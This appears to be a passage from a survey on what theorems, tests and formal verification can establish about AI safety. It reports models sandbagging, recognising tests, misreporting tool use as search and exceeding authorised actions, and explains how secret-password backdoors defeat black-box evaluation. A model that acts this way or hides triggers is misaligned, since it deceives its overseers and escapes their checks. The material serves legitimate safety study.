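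Fixed precision gives another unconditional limit. Real hardware uses a fixed number of bits for each value, often 16 or 32, however long the input. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves that transformers with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision belong to a smaller class, AC0, whose circuits use only "and", "or" and "not" gates. Adding blank tokens to the prompt as extra working space doesn't change this. AC0 circuits cannot determine at every length whether most of the bits in a list are 1, so neither can these transformers.

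Very few theorems specify the size at which a model must fail. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) does this for a single layer. Suppose a prompt lists the landlord and the boss of each of $n$ people and then asks for the boss of Ann's landlord. A layer with $H$ attention heads (copies of the attention operation that run in parallel), vectors of $d$ numbers and $p$ bits per number cannot answer every such question correctly if

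$$H(d+1)p < n \log_2 n.$$

The right-hand side is the number of bits needed to write down one complete list, and the left-hand side limits how much information about that list can reach the position where the answer appears. With 12 heads, 768 numbers per vector and 16 bits per number, the left-hand side is 147,648, so the layer must sometimes fail once there are about 11,000 people. The proof also shows that with 20,000 people, this layer would be wrong for at least 16 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of lists. That is much more informative than a worst-case result, but the proof covers only one layer, and real language models have dozens.

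*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves the first unconditional limit for multi-layer transformers that read text from left to right. To apply $L$ functions in sequence, a model with $L$ layers needs vectors whose length grows at least as fast as some positive power of the number of tokens. If that power were one quarter, vectors of 4,000 numbers would satisfy the condition for prompts of up to 256 trillion tokens, ignoring constant factors. Adding one more layer also makes the task exponentially easier.

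### Growing inputs and real prompts

Most of these theorems are asymptotic, meaning that they describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. If TC0 differs from NC1, each transformer fails to compose permutations at some input length, but a deeper transformer can still succeed at that length. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that for any length $T$, a transformer whose number of layers grows only with the logarithm of $T$ can simulate any finite automaton on inputs of that length.

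*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) makes this more concrete for another problem that probably lies outside TC0, deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. With suitable weights, a transformer with $d$ layers can solve it for every network of up to

$$2^{(d-20)/2}$$

points. For 60 layers, this is about a million points. In this construction a network of $n$ points takes up more than $n^3$ tokens, so a prompt of 128,000 tokens has room for about 50 points, and 30 layers are enough for those. The asymptotic limit is real, but a model of that size would run out of room in its prompt long before it ran out of layers.

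The theorems also concern exact solutions. They do not rule out a transformer that composes 99.9 per cent of long lists correctly, since it still fails to solve the problem exactly. Ruling out a harmful ability requires a much stronger result, because an attacker might be satisfied with a method that works half the time.

### Counting the steps in actual models

Since written steps remove the limit, a more modest safety argument has become popular, namely that a model can do long chains of reasoning only by writing down intermediate results, which people can then read. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify this with opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations in a model that does not pass through an interpretable intermediate result. For an ordinary language model, they count the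 tokens as interpretable and everything inside a pass as opaque.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use circuits whose operations, such as addition or multiplication, take one or two numbers at a time. These circuits have to add numbers in pairs, so a sum of 1,152 numbers takes 11 rounds. They went through Google's Gemma 3 models operation by operation and calculated upper bounds for prompts of the maximum length. They also wrote a program that calculates such bounds automatically but misses some ways of shortening the circuit.

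| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound by program |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

Doubling the prompt length makes little difference, adding 8 steps for the smallest model and 20 for the largest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also tested a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It uses 11 billion per token, about as many as Gemma 3 12B, but the program gave it a bound of only 4,096. They infer that such models probably have lower depth, though part of the difference comes from this model having 28 layers while Gemma 3 12B has 48.

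These numbers depend heavily on what counts as one step. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, allow each gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values, and limit the circuit to $10^{26}$ gates. They get a bound of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half the earlier figure. The model hasn't changed, but their gates can do more at once and they found a shorter circuit. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of $d$ numbers and a prompt of $S$ tokens, their estimate is roughly

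$$L\,(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17),$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 100 layers, vectors of 16,384 numbers and a prompt of a million tokens would have a depth of about 9,300.

An upper bound on a model's depth doesn't by itself show that the model can't do a particular task. That also requires a lower bound for the task, which is a proof that every circuit of reasonable size that performs it is deeper than the model. In the permutation example, one of Sheffield and colleagues' gates can combine two permutations of five items, so composing a million permutations takes a depth of only 20. The bound of 1,954 therefore doesn't rule out that Gemma can compose any practical number of them, but it doesn't prove that Gemma can either.

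A high depth figure can also be misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth for its design because each of its 61 layers runs two repetitive rescaling procedures of about 100 steps each. These add 12,200 steps, but each procedure works on only 16 numbers and involves nothing the model has learned. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition.

Opaque depth is more useful for comparing architectures. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with written reasoning whose opaque depth was above 17,000. A model that instead fed its internal vectors back into its first layer for 1,000 steps, without turning them into words, would have 1,000 times the opaque depth of a single pass. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports that transformers which loop internally can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought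 can do in the same number of steps. If a model can also store unreadable vectors between queries and build on them later, Brown-Cohen and colleagues cannot bound its opaque depth in terms of its size and the length of its text.

Even for a given architecture, the opaque depth depends on what counts as interpretable. Some experimental models feed a blend of several possible tokens into the next step instead of a single token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count these blends as interpretable, so the opaque depth is that of one pass. Sheffield and colleagues count them as opaque because such blends weren't part of the model's original training on text, so the depth grows with every step of reasoning. Their definition also treats ordinary written reasoning as interpretable, even if later training has made it garbled. This lets developers calculate the depth before they train a model, but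 a low figure doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand what the model writes.

Depth also does not track ability closely. Sheffield and colleagues estimate from open models and trends in computing power that depth would grow about 22% a year. In *Think Fast*, Gould and Ward (2026) tested leading models without written reasoning on more than 30,000 questions. They measured how long people take on tasks that a model gets right half the time. That time has doubled roughly every year for six years, and it exceeds three minutes for GPT-5.5. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from something other than depth.

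OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the company's current leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Yet Astra's written reasoning is substantially less useful for monitoring than that of OpenAI's earlier models. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may be part of the reason, since the models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, but the public evidence doesn't establish the cause.

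Using any of these bounds as evidence of safety requires showing that the harm in question takes a long chain of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, some planning problems are too hard for circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with the input length. Sheffield and colleagues hope that the same is true of plotting to escape human control, which might require a model to develop and revise a strategy. That is plausible for an elaborate new plan, but a model may need far fewer steps to follow a plan it has seen in its training data. A model that has memorised a customer's password needs hardly any reasoning to reveal it.

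## What tests without a failure can establish

When no theorem rules out a harmful behaviour, developers test for it. Suppose they give a model 3,000 prompts and it never reveals a customer's password. If those prompts resemble the ones users will send, the test puts a likely upper limit on how often the model will fail, but it doesn't prove that the model never will.

### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the probability that the model fails on a random prompt. Each test comes out clean with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent tests all come out clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the value of $p$ that would leave a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

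$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure give a 95 per cent upper confidence limit of about 0.1 per cent on the failure rate. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests don't exclude a rate of 0.1 per cent, which would mean 10,000 failures on average in ten million uses.

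A few thousand random tests will probably miss rarer failures. If one prompt in a million triggers the failure, 3,000 random prompts all miss it with probability $0.999999^{3000} \approx 0.997$, although ten million uses would trigger it ten times on average. Excluding a failure rate of one in a million with 95 per cent confidence takes three million clean tests. At the same confidence level, a single clean test excludes only failure rates above 95 per cent.

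The 95 per cent confidence level means that if the true failure rate were at or above the limit, at most 5 per cent of such test runs would produce no failures. It is not the probability that this particular model's rate is below the limit, which also depends on what people had reason to believe beforehand. Clean tests are strong evidence against frequent failures but very weak evidence against rare ones. Suppose people think the model either never fails or fails on one prompt in a hundred, and consider both equally likely. After 3,000 clean tests, they can be almost certain that it never fails. If the alternative is instead a failure on one prompt in a million, the same tests raise the probability that it never fails from 50 per cent to only about 50.1 per cent.

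The testers must also notice a failure when it happens. If their grader catches only a share $s$ of failures, each test reveals one with probability $sp$. The limit becomes $3/(sn)$, so it doubles if the grader misses half of all failures.

### When tests differ from use

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and come from the same distribution as the prompts in deployment. Thirty rewordings of each of 100 prompts may provide little more evidence than 100 tests, which would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3 per cent. If developers fix every failure they find and then rerun the same prompts, a clean result may show only that they fixed those cases. Users may also send different prompts once a model can do more. Attackers violate the same-distribution assumption completely, because they search for prompts that cause failures.

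*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to make its tests resemble deployment as closely as possible. The researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and let the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast, which the researchers check after release by running the same graders on real traffic.

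The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series. For comparable kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92 per cent of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that caused trouble in the past, were right 54 per cent of the time. But the researchers had also predicted in advance that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming that every rate stays the same, and the results for GPT-5.4 did not support this. Many of its rates had hardly changed from the previous model.

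The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and the real environment, for example in how tools behave. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A test with the right prompts can therefore still give a wrong forecast if the model's tools respond differently than they do in real use.

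The sample also leaves out business customers, developers who use OpenAI's API, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A low failure rate in the sample doesn't guarantee a low rate in the rest of OpenAI's traffic.

Even a perfect simulation has to be large to rule out rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's limit at about one failure in 200,000 messages. By the rule of three, ruling out even that rate with 95 per cent confidence takes 600,000 replies without a failure. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million of them.

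Models can also recognise tests. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified 5.4 per cent of real traffic and 5.1 per cent of simulated traffic as evaluations, but almost 100 per cent of traditional tests. The simulated traffic lacks most of the clues that reveal a test. A model that behaves well on a traditional test may therefore do so only because it has recognised the test.

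### Hidden triggers

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, turns this worry into theorems. A black-box evaluator sees only a model's inputs and outputs. In Srivastava's setting, the model computes a hidden variable that equals 1 on some inputs, the triggers, and 0 on all others. An unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one except on triggers. The theorems use four quantities:

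- $m$ is the number of tests.
- $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability with which a test input is a trigger.
- $\delta$ is the lowest probability with which an input in deployment is a trigger, and is larger than $\varepsilon$.
- $L$ is the difference in average harm between triggers and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The evaluator wants to estimate the model's risk, meaning the average harm per use in deployment. A passive evaluator draws $m$ independent test inputs. With probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, none of them is a trigger, and the safe and the unsafe model then give the same results. The evaluator has no basis for giving the two models different estimates, but their risks differ by at least $\delta L$, so the average error over the two models is at least half of that. Srivastava's proof gives up another factor of two, and concludes that for at least one of the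 two models the expected error is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

Suppose that one input in a million is a trigger in testing and one in ten is a trigger in deployment, and that every trigger causes the maximum harm. After 3,000 tests, the expected error is still at least 2.5 percentage points for one of the two models. If none of those tests fails, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate, but only for inputs like those in the tests.

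An adaptive evaluator can try any input and choose each one in the light of earlier answers. To make this useless, Srivastava scatters the triggers over all inputs with a random function, so that each new input has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being a trigger whatever the evaluator has learned so far. The chance of finding one in $m$ tries is at most $m\varepsilon$, and the worst-case expected error is at least

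$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$

This bound contains $\varepsilon$ where the first had $\delta$, which makes it much weaker. Triggers scattered at random are, on average, as rare in deployment as in the tests. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the bound only guarantees an error of about one in four million. The theorem shows that clever questioning can't find such triggers quickly, but it doesn't show that they add up to a large risk.

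The risk can be large only if something in deployment supplies the triggers. Srivastava's third theorem uses a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but too hard to reverse without a secret key. Each input is a pair of strings, and the model misbehaves if applying the function to the second string gives the first. Random pairs almost never meet this condition. The deployment environment has the key and can make every input a trigger, so $\delta = 1$. Under standard but unproven assumptions in cryptography, no evaluator with realistic computing power can find a trigger without the key.

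The proof also requires that the evaluator can't compute the function in the forward direction, because otherwise it could pick any second string, compute the matching first string and have a trigger. Under this condition, the cryptography seems unnecessary, because a plain password works just as well. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its prompt contains a secret random string of 128 bits, and every prompt in deployment contains it. An evaluator that makes a trillion guesses has about a 3 in $10^{27}$ chance of finding the string, and this calculation doesn't depend on any unproven assumption.

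### What access to internals changes

Srivastava's last theorem concerns white-box evaluators, who can inspect a model's internals. They use a probe, which is a detector that reads the internals and reports whether the hidden variable is 1. The probe's quality $\gamma$ is the share of triggers that it detects plus the share of other inputs that it correctly passes, minus 1. To estimate the risk to within $t$, with a probability of error of at most $\eta$, the theorem asks for

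$$\frac{18}{\gamma^2 t^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

samples from deployment and as many from the test distribution. The number of triggers among the test inputs no longer matters, and Srivastava concludes that probes get round the limits of black-box testing.

But the comparison isn't fair, because this evaluator has inputs from deployment and the black-box evaluators did not. Anyone with such inputs can run the model on them and measure the harm directly. This takes about 18,400 inputs for an error of at most one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, while the formula for a perfect probe requires about 990,000 from each source. The proof also seems to contain a mistake. If a probe never raises a false alarm but misses half of the triggers, the formula for the average harm on triggers gives twice the true value.

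Access to a network's internals can still help in ways the theorem doesn't cover. An evaluator who finds the part of the network that checks for a password has evidence of a trigger without ever typing the password. But no general theorem guarantees that such a search will succeed, and a search that finds nothing, like a series of prompts that produces no failure, doesn't rule out a trigger.

### Which systems have hidden triggers

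Srivastava gives two everyday examples. A developer rarely tests a self-driving car in snow, and a customer then drives it in a snowy region. A chatbot's test prompts contain almost no abusive language, but some users write mostly abuse. The theorem about passive testing applies to both cases, but an evaluator who thinks of snow can test the car in snow. The theorems are a serious obstacle only for triggers that nobody thinks of or someone has deliberately hidden.

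The closest match to Srivastava's constructions is a model with a backdoor, trained to misbehave when a secret phrase appears. A model that recognises evaluations also matches if it behaves worse whenever it believes its users are real. GPT-5.2 can clearly tell traditional tests from real traffic, but that is not evidence that it behaves worse when it believes its users are real. Srivastava stresses that his constructions are worst cases and do not imply that models trained in the usual way have hidden triggers.

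### Estimating rare failures from small samples

The rule of three uses only one fact about each test, whether the model failed. Several recent methods use more information from each test, so they can estimate much lower failure rates from the same number of tests.

A language model's answers to the same request can vary at random, so one harmless answer doesn't rule out a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models, without any tricks to get around the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. With 10,000 random answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

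Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so they use importance sampling. They change the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, draw $k$ answers $y_1, \ldots, y_k$ from it, and correct for the change:

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(y_i)\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}.$$

Here $h(y_i)$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, and $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the original model and the unsafe version, respectively, give exactly that answer. If the unsafe version is a thousand times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer gets a weight of 1/1000. With 500 samples, Angell and colleagues can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. By the rule of three, 500 clean answers from the original model would only have put the probability of a harmful answer below 0.6 per cent.

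The method requires the model's weights, and it works well only if the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original. If the original can give a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version almost never gives, a small sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change the estimate greatly. For one request about belittling someone because of their gender, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion. For a harmless-looking paraphrase, it was 1.5 in a thousand, 300 million times as high. A very low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about other prompts that mean the same thing.

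In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) deal with this variation between prompts by measuring each test prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts, and on a suitable logarithmic scale the growth is close to a straight line. They therefore fit a line to the ten riskiest test prompts and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

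For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁶) and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10,000 (10⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would then produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts, even though none of the test prompts is likely to have produced it.

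Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast misuse across 90,000, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all their settings for the riskiest prompt, 72 per cent of the forecasts were that close, and 34 per cent of the forecasts were too low. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. The method also needs test prompts from the same distribution as those in deployment, so it can forecast for more prompts but not for different kinds of prompts.

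Failures also tend to cluster. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on school maths problems with changing names and numbers. In one type of problem, 82 per cent of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. The paper's method finds which values cause failures, tests those more often and corrects the estimated failure rate for the extra testing. In the best case, it matched the precision of random testing with 156 times fewer runs. It also separated models that look equally good on ordinary tests. On one type of problem, two models with over 99.9 per cent accuracy had failure rates of 0.025 and 0.061 per cent.

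This method can't learn anything until a test fails. Until then, it keeps drawing inputs as before, and the rule of three applies unchanged. Kim and colleagues left out the combinations of models and problems in which failures were too rare to study, but those are the cases where a safety argument would need the method most.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid this difficulty by measuring how close each answer comes to a failure. They score every answer for excessive length or repetition. The method keeps the prompts with the worst scores, generates variations on them, and repeats the process. If each of three rounds keeps the worst tenth, and a fifth of the final prompts cause a full failure, the overall probability of failure is $0.1^3 \times 0.2$, or one in 5,000. Eshra and colleagues obtained estimates from as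 few as 200 evaluations, without access to the models' internals. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often failures happen in deployment.

All four methods rely on a connection between the failures they look for and something easier to observe, such as an unsafe version of the model, a smooth trend, a cluster or a near miss. A model with a secret password may have none of these, because its answers to every prompt without the password can be exactly those of a safe model. The methods are an advance for failures that arise by accident and have no sharp line between them and normal behaviour, but they don't help evaluators find a well-hidden trigger from answers to other prompts alone.

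### Arguments from inability

Besides testing what a model does, developers have relied on tests of what it can do. In an inability argument, a developer claims that a model is safe because it cannot cause a given harm. In full, the claim is that no prompt, tool or further training would enable the model to cause that harm. The rule of three cannot support this claim, because nobody can draw a random sample from all the tools and training methods that people may invent.

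The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* sets out how such an argument could work. The institute is part of the British government, and a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a given context, as regulators require in aviation and nuclear power. The template covers cyberattacks and has three steps:

1. Divide the risk into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. One scenario is that the model helps a non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Only the easiest scenarios need tests, since a model that can't manage those is very unlikely to manage harder ones.
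2. For each of these scenarios, choose practice tasks that require the same skills, such as breaking into a computer that someone has set up for the purpose. Experts or trials with people have to justify the choice.
3. Test the model on these tasks, and show that the tests were good enough to reveal what it can do.

The argument is that if a model fails the tasks, it lacks a skill the harm requires and so can't cause the harm. This argument is valid, but each of its premises could be false. Scenarios that are easy for people may be hard for a model, and vice versa, so the tests may leave out a scenario in which the model could cause the harm. The model may also find a way to cause the harm without the skill that the tasks measure.

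*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concentrates on the third step. A model that completes a task certainly has the capability to do it, so tests give a lower bound on what the model can do. They give no upper bound, because a better method might succeed where the testers failed. Popper's asymmetry applies here too, with a successful attack as the example that proves the capability exists.

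Tests can greatly understate what a model can do. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of software flaws of a common type. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning software that organises its work and connects it to tools, without changing its weights. It exploited 71 per cent of the flaws at the first attempt, and all of them when it had several attempts. Concluding from the first result that the existing model could not exploit the other flaws would have been wrong.

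Barnett and Thiergart point to two further difficulties. A model that lacks one part of a skill may pick it up from information in its prompt. A model may also recognise a test and fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Training a model on the task can reveal abilities it is holding back, but only if people can supply good examples, which they cannot do for an attack that no human has thought of.

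They accept that tests can support a narrower claim about misuse. For this claim, evaluators need to find only what an attacker could get a model to do, not everything it could do. They may have advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model without safety training and the chance to train it further. If they still can't get the model to do something harmful, less skilled attackers will probably fail too. These advantages disappear if someone steals or publishes the weights, and they may be too small against a government. A model that acts on its own might also use abilities that no human has brought out.

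When a model fails even the simplest tasks despite serious efforts by experts, the failures can be very strong evidence that it lacks the capability. Barnett and Thiergart therefore go too far when they say that failed tests are not strong evidence of absence. The GPT-4 Turbo example shows how wide the margin needs to be. The AI Security Institute similarly concludes that the argument works for systems of low capability and that confidence in it should fall as test results approach the danger threshold. A proof about a model's architecture could give a true upper bound, but the known proofs cover a single pass and exclude tools.

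### The threshold decisions of 2026

In early 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported that he expected this because models were reaching the top of the tests. LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory biology, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75 per cent on finding errors in laboratory instructions, close to human experts' 79 per cent.

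In cybersecurity, events have largely proved Shlegeris right. OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, of which "High" and "Critical" require stronger protection. In February 2026 it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity at launch, and called this a precaution in the model's system card. On 7 August it said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level, a decision it describes in *Path to Astra* (2026).

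The August statement and the September decision are different kinds of claim. "Cannot rule out" means that the inability argument has failed, even though the model might still lack the capability. OpenAI nevertheless paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter controls, which was reasonable if the burden of proof lies with those who say a model is safe. The September decision went further and placed the model above the threshold.

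Some inability arguments have not failed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) states that Mythos 5 without safeguards can give significant help to attackers with ample resources. But Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. That judgment is still an inability argument, at a higher level of danger. By the AI Security Institute's reasoning, it deserves less confidence than the same argument about a weaker model, because a model that already gives significant help is closer to the threshold.

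Where companies can no longer argue that a model is incapable of dangerous things, they rely on safeguards. Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that developers would start claiming instead that a model can't do such things under close supervision. OpenAI gives only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. On 28 September Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

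An argument that a system is safe because of its safeguards needs its own non-existence claim, that no prompt within an attacker's reach gets past them. If the safeguards stop the model on 3,000 random harmful requests, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that they fail on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 requests of that sort. That doesn't rule out a prompt that gets past them, and an attacker who can keep trying new approaches needs to find only one.

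## How formal verification covers untested cases

Formal verification means proving that a formal model of a system meets a specification. Unlike a clean test record, such a proof can cover cases nobody has tested. The usual method for systems that keep running is mathematical induction.

### Finding a condition that every step preserves

Suppose a counter starts at 0, adds 2 at every step and must never equal 1,001. Induction can prove that it never does by using the condition "the counter is even". This holds at 0, adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, and 1,001 is odd. Induction can't directly prove the rule itself, "the counter is not 1,001", even though it is true at every step. The counter never reaches 999, but the rule allows it, and adding 2 to 999 gives 1,001.

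In general, a proof of this kind needs a condition $I$ that passes three checks:

- Every starting state satisfies $I$.
- Every step from a state that satisfies $I$ leads to another state that satisfies $I$.
- No bad state satisfies $I$.

The first two checks establish that $I$ is an invariant, and the third establishes that it is strong enough to prove the property. Each check covers at most one step, so the proof is no longer for a trillion steps than for ten. Because the counter in this example never goes down, watching it pass 1,001 would also settle the question. But if the counter added or subtracted 2 at random, no amount of watching could rule out a later 1,001, while the proof with "even" would still work unchanged.

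A system may still be safe when a condition fails the second check, and excluding more states often repairs the condition. To rule out 1,001 for the original counter, the condition must also exclude 999, then 997, and so on down to 1. After 500 corrections, the condition is "the counter is not an odd number from 1 to 1,001", which passes all three checks. A program can make such corrections automatically, but the process doesn't always end. For the counter that can also subtract, the condition must also exclude 1,003, 1,005 and every larger odd number.

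Finding a good invariant is often the hardest part of a proof, and language models now help with it. *ConVer* (2026) uses them to write loop invariants, as well as contracts that state what each part of a program assumes and guarantees. With the best of three models, the share of 24 hard programs on which the process converged rose from 42 to 62 per cent. On another 11 programs, each model succeeded on six or seven, and all three failed on the same four. A wrong invariant wastes time but can't produce a false proof, as long as a sound checker carries out the three checks.

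### Following a whole region through a network

Verifying a neural network that answers once and stops requires no induction over time, but the network has far too many inputs to test. Its specification usually combines a region of inputs with a condition on the outputs, such as "if no colour value in this picture changes by more than one level, the answer is still 'cat'". A 32-by-32-pixel picture has 3,072 colour values. If each can go up by one, go down by one or stay the same, the region contains $3^{3072}$ pictures, a number with 1,466 digits.

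A verifier deals with all of them together by calculating bounds. Consider a toy network whose input $x$ lies between 0 and 1:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(x+1), \qquad b = \text{ReLU}(x+2), \qquad y = b - a.$$

ReLU is a common operation that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose the specification is that $y$ is always above 0.4, which is true because $y$ is always 1. The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity. Here $a$ lies between 1 and 2, and $b$ between 2 and 3, so $y$ lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct but too wide to prove the specification, because the method doesn't account for $a$ and $b$ rising together.

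Splitting the region makes the bounds tighter. If $x$ lies between 0 and 0.5, then $a$ is at most 1.5 and $b$ is at least 2, so $y$ is at least 0.5. The same calculation gives the same bound on $y$ for the other half. The two halves cover every input, so the specification holds.

A verifier can also track how the quantities depend on each other, for example with zonotopes, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes. A zonotope has a centre and a list of directions, and it contains every point reachable from the centre by moving along each direction by any amount from −1 to 1. In the toy network, $x = 0.5 + 0.5\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ lies between −1 and 1. Then $a = 1.5 + 0.5\epsilon$ and $b = 2.5 + 0.5\epsilon$, so the $\epsilon$ terms cancel in the subtraction and $b - a$ is exactly 1.

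A ReLU unit makes this harder when its input could be either positive or negative. The verifier must then either use a set that is slightly too large or treat the two cases separately, and $k$ such units can produce $2^k$ combinations.

A run can end with a proof, a counterexample (an input in the region that breaks the condition) or no answer before time runs out. Bounds that are too wide lead to no answer rather than a counterexample, because they can include outputs that no input produces, such as $y = 0$ in the first bounds for the toy network.

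### The 2026 verification competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 verifiers did on the 3,373 questions in the competition's main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bounds with splitting. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182 others, together 93.8 per cent of the questions. Of the remaining 209, it got one wrong and left the rest unanswered.

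Almost a third of the questions concern tiny sentence classifiers, so the overall figure says little about larger networks. The winner's results on some of the question sets were as follows:

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class throughout a box around rewordings | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Rules for turn advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
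| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | The controlled system stays in a safe set | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same class after small pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same class after small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Same class after pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

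The collision-avoidance networks show how much the methods have improved. Early verifiers took from seconds to days per question, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers answered all 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

Each safety certificate is a neural network that defines a set of states for a controlled system. The verifier must show that every state in the set obeys the safety constraints and that no step leads out of the set. These are the second and third checks for an invariant, applied to a continuous range of states with two to six dimensions.

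Larger networks are not always harder to verify. VGGNet16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, yet the winner proved all 18 of VGGNet16's properties, though some of them allow changes to only a single pixel. Transformers combine more kinds of non-linear operation, which makes good bounds harder to find. The vision transformer properties are also harder than average because their proposers removed pictures that a simple verifier could handle and pictures with easily found counterexamples.

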